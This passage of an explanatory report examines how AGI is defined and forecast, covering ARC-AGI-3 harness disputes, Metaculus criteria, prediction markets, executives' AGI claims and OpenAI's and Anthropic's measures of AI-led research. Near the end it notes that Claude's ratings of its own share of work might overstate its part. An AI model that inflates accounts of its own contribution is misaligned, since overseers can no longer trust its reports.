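CHC theory describes differences between people, and machines may not vary in the same way. A vocabulary test is informative about a person partly because people with large vocabularies also tend to reason well. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for knowledge and zero for reasoning, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing each ability separately instead of inferring one from another. They also cite research in which the abilities of many AI systems rose together with the computing power used to train them. But each test is still a small sample. An examiner who gives a person ten spatial puzzles assumes the person would do about as well on an eleventh, and that assumption is weaker for a machine.

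As with any published test, a model may have trained on the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or writing similar ones. Burnell and colleagues' secret tests are a stronger defence, but they make the result harder for outsiders to check.

The human baseline is another weak point. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts for lacking a robust comparison with people, and Hendrycks and colleagues' table of scores has no row for humans. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, not merely someone with a degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably score lower, even though the standard is named after them.

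No one has established what a machine's test results imply about the work it can do. Burnell and colleagues think a system that cannot plan will struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to show such links. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim to predict automation.

Even so, one strong argument for human tests is that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence with little reference to the psychologists who had already defined it. Using the psychologists' tests at least requires forecasters to consider ordinary abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation, that a list of impressive achievements would omit.

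The hardest dispute is over whether workarounds for a missing ability should count. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they disguise a weakness, since rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of work. Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes, not by how, so they would count notes as memory if the notes did everything a memory would do. How well the best AI of September 2026 did at a set of computer games depends on which view one takes.

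### ARC-AGI-3

In the early ARC benchmarks, a test-taker saw a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, worked out the rule and applied it to a new grid. Practice should not have helped much, but developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training.

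ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's replacement, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It must discover what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic notions such as objects, gravity and symmetry. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different from them.

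To score a level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. The human figure is roughly that of the median person who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that matches human efficiency on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game.

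The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and the company blamed the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, for the low score. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and a few brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material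 instead of deleting it, as its own products do, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it used one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to make comparisons fair.

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness let the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 of the private games for several settings of how long the model thinks:

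| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cited the 62.7% figure, which the foundation had published on the same day. The two figures come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Extra thinking barely changed the score with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that with the standard harness, the model spent much of its effort recovering what it had already worked out.

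With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its score of 62.7% is probably also higher than the average person's would be, since testers averaged about 48% on the public games and the private games are harder for people.

Other companies soon caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, had GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The 99.95% it lists for GPT-6 matches its score with the Provider Adapter, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the standard-harness scores from March. Smaller models remain far behind, with several scoring under 6%. For the strongest models, the benchmark has reached *saturation*, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish them.

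### Which system took the test?

If someone had forecast in the spring that an AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the forecast would have needed to specify the harness to be checkable, because Astra met that target with one harness and missed it with the other.

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses, because the software built around a model contains its designers' ideas about how to play, and a high score partly reflects those ideas. In the foundation's early trials, researchers built a harness for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the games. On one game they had not studied, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97%, and on another the score stayed at 0%.

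That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter. Preserved reasoning and summaries of old material are general forms of memory, and OpenAI's products use them for every kind of task. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. The higher score is better evidence for forecasting whether an AI system can learn new games as efficiently as people. The standard harness only shows how models compare when each has the same minimal support. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now reports both scores.

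Even a perfect score on an ARC test would not settle whether a system is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that Astra's result does not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. A developer might also have trained a model on many similar games, which no one could tell from the score alone. The foundation plans harder tests, possibly of open-ended innovation. Moving to a new test after each pass is reasonable for research but awkward for forecasting, because no result in the series would count as reaching AGI. Failing a test is still evidence that a system is not AGI.

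### Which timelines use these definitions

Aguilera Briones examined, under several families of definition, the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on human psychology or skill acquisition. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the ARC-AGI-3 results have since changed the evidence on learning. Neither limitation undermines Aguilera Briones's main point that *Levels of AGI*, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's measure are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one.

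Most prominent timelines do not define their targets by intelligence or cognitive tests. The AI Impacts surveys and the AI Futures Project define theirs by what AI can do in place of human workers or experts. Universal intelligence cannot serve as a target because nobody can measure it, and Burnell and colleagues' framework still lacks many of the tests it needs. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues made one brief forecast on their own scale, that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

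*Levels of AGI* has been used more. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* focused on preparing for AI at Level 4 on that scale, which means performing at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It called it "plausible" that such AI would arrive by 2030, but gave no probability and named no test. Public forecasting platforms name tests because strangers who bet against each other need a result that neither side can dispute.

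## Resolution criteria on public forecasting platforms

Journalists often take forecasters' date for AGI from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus combines the submissions into a community forecast, giving recent ones more weight. Most of the AGI dates come from two of its questions. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was open with a median of 3 September 2027 between July and October 2026. The strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was still open in early December 2026 with a median of 15 April 2030.

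### The weak question

The weak question opened in January 2020 and has four conditions, each of which a typical college graduate is supposed to find easy.

One condition is that the system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program, and the program has to convince them that the person is the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest condition because it was the only one with an opponent. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran a test of this type. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. The conversations lasted only five minutes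 and the judges were not experts, so a strict reading of "reliably" could still exclude the result.

The system must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can settle. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

The mathematics condition requires a system to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. In 2016 that was 600 points out of 800, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4. But the training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show this, so a strict judge might fail a model that answered every question correctly.

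The last condition is that the system must learn to play Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, from the screen and the normal controls. It must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. The game became a standard problem for AI researchers because it gives no points until the player has completed a long series of correct actions, so a program that learns from points gets no feedback until then. Specialised programs had found all 24 rooms by 2018, but they needed billions of frames.

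One unified system has to do all of this, so four specialised programs behind one menu would not count. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects in the game.

According to Blockchain News, Mollick thought in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives the same assessment, along with a guess that scaled-up versions of existing game-playing systems could probably complete the game without special training.

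Montezuma's Revenge no longer looks hard for general models, but they appear not to have been tested on it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 into compact sets of logical rules. That skill is useful in a maze of locked doors like Montezuma's Revenge. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that general models also finished Pokémon games in 2026, one of them in about 50 hours of play. Nothing happens in those games until the player acts, but in Montezuma's Revenge the skull keeps rolling while the model thinks. Someone would have to pause the game between moves, which the word "equivalent" in the rules seems to allow. A language model has probably also read descriptions of the rooms, so a judge would have to decide whether it had learned the game in the intended sense.

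### The strong question

Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the strong question seven months after the weak one opened. The forecasting site Manifold has a copy of it, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives the rules in full. At least some humans must be able to meet each condition, which is a much higher standard than the typical graduate:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine
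- assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to virology, and at least 90% on average
- at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the first program the system submits for each problem

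Leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU since about 2024, but the 75% minimum for each subject may be harder to meet. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU's questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of those on virology, so a system that knows virology could score under 75% because the answer key is wrong. Import AI (2026) reports that models can complete week-long programming tasks, and such models should easily meet the APPS condition. Developers now publish scores on harder coding tests, so meeting this condition probably depends on someone running an old benchmark.

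Assembling the model car is arguably the hardest of the eight conditions in the two questions. Import AI describes two trials in which Anthropic tested Claude models on a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all of them except repositioning a ball, without help, in under ten minutes. That is very fast progress at controlling a robot, but assembling a model car takes hands that can hold small parts and feel when they fit.

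A two-hour Turing test is expensive to arrange, and developers have little reason to want one because they train their products to say that they are AI. Passing would require behaviour that a company would regard as a fault. The best available evidence comes from five-minute typed conversations, so it is a poor guide to how a system would perform over two hours with a hostile expert who can send sound recordings.

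The strong question can resolve without anyone running these tests. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. The resolution date is the day the public first heard about the system and its capabilities, even if the judges reach their verdict much later.

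### What four conditions do to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of some year, one system will have a 95% chance of meeting each of three conditions and a 50% chance of meeting the fourth. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

Making the three easy conditions certain would raise the probability of meeting all four only to 50%, whereas raising the fourth condition's probability to 95% would bring it to 81%. Nearly all the doubt comes from the fourth condition, so news about the other three should hardly change the forecast.

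The conditions aren't really independent, because a system good enough for the hardest one will probably pass the rest. If it always does, the joint probability is 50%. If no system fails more than one condition, it is 35%. The forecaster's answer must lie between these figures, so correlation affects it less than the fourth condition does.

That condition can remain unresolved because nobody tests it. Suppose existing AI could already explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but there was only a 30% chance each year that someone would run the experiment and publish it. The chance of no published run after two years would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the median date would be about two years away. That date would come sooner if someone decided to run and publish the experiment, but not if AI improved.

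### Medians that moved in both directions

The ranges in this table cover the middle half of the community's probability.

| Snapshot | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | May 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 (November 2025 to December 2029) | – |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | – |
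| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Early 2026 | February 2028 | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
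| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

Forecast dates have come much closer since 2020, when the Metaculus median was about fifty years away, according to Longterm Wiki. Since 2024 they have moved back and forth. In June 2025 the weak question's median on Metaculus was 20 months away. A year later it was 24 months away, so the forecast date had moved back by about 16 months. The strong question's median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025. By October it had moved three and a half years later, and in December 2026 it was within eleven days of the February 2025 forecast.

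*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar reversal among AI experts. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. Metaculus forecasters were slow to follow. Their median date for strong AGI hardly changed between October 2025 and June 2026, then moved more than two years earlier within a few months.

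### Are forecasters predicting the criteria or the idea?

It is odd that the medians follow opinion about coding agents, which have almost nothing to do with Atari games or model cars. One explanation is that many forecasters skip the rules and instead predict when AGI will arrive. Metaculus encourages this by keeping the words "artificial general intelligence" in the strong question's web address and by asking in other questions what the world will be like "five years after AGI".

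The factors that users have attached to the strong question include a collapse in AI funding, export controls, a war over Taiwan and the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update. None of the factors concerns robotic hands. In October 2025, a leading factor for the weak question on Metaculus, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at a Viennese art university.

Metaculus's own forecasts also conflict. Besides its two AGI questions, the site asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and in the second half of 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the strong AGI median at the time. Taken literally, the forecasts have superintelligence arriving before a system that meets the strong question's requirements, which include chatting for two hours, passing some exams and assembling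 a model car. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for the weak AGI question. Still, a forecaster who had all three sets of rules in mind would want to explain the order.

One possible explanation is that a superintelligence might appear before anyone had tested it on a model car. Some forecasters clearly read the rules. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. General progress in AI also affects whether the written criteria are met, since better models are more likely to pass and their developers are more likely to say so. The community median probably combines forecasts based on the written criteria with forecasts based on general progress, in proportions that nobody has measured.

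There is a separate dispute about whether the criteria are a good stand-in for AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator finds it absurd to call the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI, perhaps because it cannot run a company or develop a medicine. The price was 76% for "too weak", though only seven people had traded, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. The complaint is still sound, because a system could meet all four conditions and be unable to learn a job.

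*Forecasting AGI* prefers a looser Manifold question, about whether AI can perform any intellectual task that a human can, because it is closer to a real definition of AGI, even if more subjective. Because this target is vague, people would argue about when AI had met it.

### Contracts that settle on an announcement

Some platforms take bets on what a company says, without judging AI's abilities. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, has a contract on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-level", "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. In June 2026 the price implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

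That month the strong question's median was 2033. The two forecasts are compatible because a company can very easily make an announcement, and the contract does not require it to be true. The company does not have to be a leading developer either, since any firm qualifies if at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or business.

A public claim that AGI has been achieved may not clearly satisfy a market's rules. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported the Nvidia chief executive's remark and the argument over what it meant. The remark comes close to the wording in Kalshi's rules if "we" meant Nvidia, but not if it meant the industry or humanity. The rules also require an official announcement made after the market opened, and a chief executive's passing comment may not be one. The contract was still trading three months later.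 Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Huang declared again in September that AGI had arrived, though this is not quite the same as saying that Nvidia had achieved it.

Contracts on a single company are narrower. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows that in spring 2026 another Kalshi contract put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI at 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket sells a new contract each year on whether OpenAI "or an official representative" will announce that it has created AGI. The 2026 contract was priced at 12% in June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026).

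ClearMarket gave the Polymarket rules a C for clarity, partly because the rules allow several sources of evidence without specifying which takes precedence if they conflict. If traders dispute the result, holders of a digital token vote on it. These voters might have to decide whether a claim made as a joke counts. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had achieved AGI internally, then edited the post to say he was joking.

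A handful of executives can also decide when to use the term "AGI" in an announcement, and anyone who knows their plans has an advantage over other traders. Kalshi's rules forbid trading on such information. Even without insider trading, a forecaster learns little about AI's abilities from these prices, since they depend on lawyers, investors and which terms are in fashion.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has several markets that depend on a judge. The one on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required agreement by "industry experts" but did not specify which experts or how many. One trader refused to bet much on those terms, saying such experts are biased. Judges can work well if the platform names them in advance and gives them a procedure, as some panel forecasts do.

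### Long waits and few traders

The weak question is due to close in 2200 and the strong one in 2199. Metaculus scores a forecast against the outcome only when the question resolves, so someone who chose a careless date in 2020 has not yet been scored on it. Forecasters earn their reputation for accuracy on short-term questions, which are scored much sooner.

On real-money exchanges, prices that overstate the chance of an AGI announcement are likely to last longer than prices that understate it, because people who bet on an announcement may collect at any time, whereas those who bet against it must wait until the end. In June 2026, a bet against any company announcing AGI before 2031 cost about 27 cents and would pay a dollar, which implied about a 73% chance of an announcement. A trader who thought the true chance was 68% would value the bet at 32 cents, an expected gain of 5 cents on 27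 over four and a half years. That is 3.8% a year, roughly what a savings account might pay, with a 68% chance of losing the whole stake. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a sensible trader would not bet to correct the price.

Beliefs about AGI itself can also distort the bets. Someone who expects AGI to bring disaster, or such abundance that money hardly matters, has little reason to tie up money in a contract that pays only if AGI arrives. An extreme case is Metaculus's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The community's answer was 1%, and a forecaster who said 99% and was right would not be alive to collect any points.

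Few people trade these contracts. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2024 had a total volume of $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*. The 2025 version reached $358,000 from about a thousand traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and the 2026 version had reached $78,000 by early June. With so little money involved, one determined buyer could probably move the price by several points.

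Kalshi's prices also imply a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 but only a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. Traders may think that a company that has not used the word by then never will, but it is at least as likely that hardly anyone had traded the later date.

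## Dates, targets and announcements from AI companies

The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates for AGI. They see new models months before the public does, so their forecasts could reflect information that isn't available to prediction markets. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* report most of the statements in this table.

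| Speaker | Date | What arrives | Test given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Two to three years from October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | The "Einstein test", without detailed rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Two to three years from January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By 2030, in a forecast from before September 2026 | AGI | None |
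| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | By 2030 | AGI | None |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Already here, September 2026 | AGI, by a standard left to the reader | None |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Already here, March and September 2026 | AGI | None |

Hassabis and Amodei both said "two to three years", but 21 months apart, so their windows don't overlap. Amodei's runs from January 2027 to January 2028 and Hassabis's from October 2028 to October 2029. Their targets also differ, since Amodei's "almost all tasks" could include physical work and Hassabis was describing cognition.

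Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Earlier in 2026 his estimate was three to five years. If he gave it in January, it ran from January 2029 to January 2031. The new range starts only three months earlier but ends fifteen months earlier, so he has mainly reduced the weight he gives to later dates. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report different earlier figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

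### The Einstein test

Hassabis's test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The test is useful because physicists already know the right answer and a system that has never seen the theory cannot recite it.

Running the test would be difficult. A single later textbook in the training data would spoil the result. Today's models also learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a failure might reflect too little training text rather than a lack of ability. The examiners would need rules on hints. They would also need to limit the number of attempts, because a system could produce the right theory among a million candidates without identifying it as correct. The model they tested would be built specially for the test, rather than one that a company sells.

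The test also fits poorly with Hassabis's definition. Almost nobody could have derived general relativity in 1915, so a system could have the full range of ordinary human abilities and still fail. A system that passed might be unable to learn an office job. Kanchwala's account does not link the estimate of two to three years to passing the test.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that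 he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. It also gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the definition in the company's charter.

Brockman had gone further in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary, he also thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. A pollster could come close to checking that claim by asking people whether they think AGI exists, and could do so now if GPT-6.2 counts as the next model.

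Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI launched Astra after training it on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang had already declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks. Astra therefore cannot have changed his mind. TechSpot wrote that on both occasions he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips.

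A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, while stressing that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

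The proposals include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace test (whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain), Steve Wozniak's coffee test (whether a robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for). For the first two, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also included the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, who regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

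Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 was the best evidence that it could learn new skills, but nobody had tested it on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

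The society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. The internal model's abilities could therefore support a claim that "OpenAI has AGI", but not a claim that "Astra is AGI".

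People who were not launching a model that week also disagreed about AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models because one could ask them to do almost anything, even though they were barely articulate. He treats generality as separate from skill. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

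### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Brockman's remark about contracts refers to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which once gave the word "AGI" legal force. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide, using the charter's definition, when AGI had been reached. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

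In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as AI systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. Because the definition says "capable of", applying it still requires a forecast of future sales. Profit is also a poor measure of generality, since a narrow system for placing advertisements might reach the figure, while a general system that OpenAI gave away would not.

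The revised agreement of October 2025 moved the decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI from the board to an independent expert panel. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not announce what test the panel would apply. They dropped the clause in April 2026, before OpenAI had made any declaration for the panel to verify.

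Five months later, Brockman could say "we're there" without contractual consequences, and nobody was required to check the claim. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and saw no commercial downside to using it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has also set itself narrower targets with dates. On 28 October 2025 Altman said in a livestream that the company was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the second target as AI that can handle entire research projects on its own. The revised Microsoft agreement, released the same day, provides for an outside judge of whether OpenAI has reached AGI, but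 not of whether it has built the intern-level assistant.

Six months before the deadline, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the intern as a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the earlier description, this definition included human direction and didn't mention discoveries. The term "intern-level" was vague enough to fit both. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the more ambitious version was a reporter's account of what the company had promised.

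Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that works all night adds the same hours to the total whether it finds an answer or pursues a mistake. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power. They were asking fewer questions in an internal support channel, and fewer of them came to the office hours that several teams held to help with experiments, though one team had stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

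The post also has more direct evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The text gives a figure only for that task length, which is at most a working day, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days.

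Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It suggested checking instead whether better models arrive faster. That is a fairer test of whether AI speeds up research, although a company can also release models faster by buying more chips or doing less testing.

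A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), returned to the subject with figures for work that agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Work given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

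The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. A month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone still failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would fill most of a person's day. This is compatible with the announcement because the definition of "intern" permits human direction. The term would have meant something quite different if it had required unaided work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. This could change the overall success rate considerably even if the agents didn't improve, because success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would be 52%. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 68%.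 A change in the mix can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

Researchers gave a mixed account of the agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top figure at $23,000.

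### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic has published a similar measurement without setting a target. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by human working time, so if people led ten one-hour tasks and Claude led one ten-hour task, Claude's share would be 50%.

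Some of the ratings came from Claude, which might overrate its own part in a project or misjudge how much the engineers did away from the keyboard. Readers cannot tell from the headline figure how large either error is. The 26% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. The 26% is the share of all work that Claude led, successfully or not, while the 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which may be only a small part of their work.

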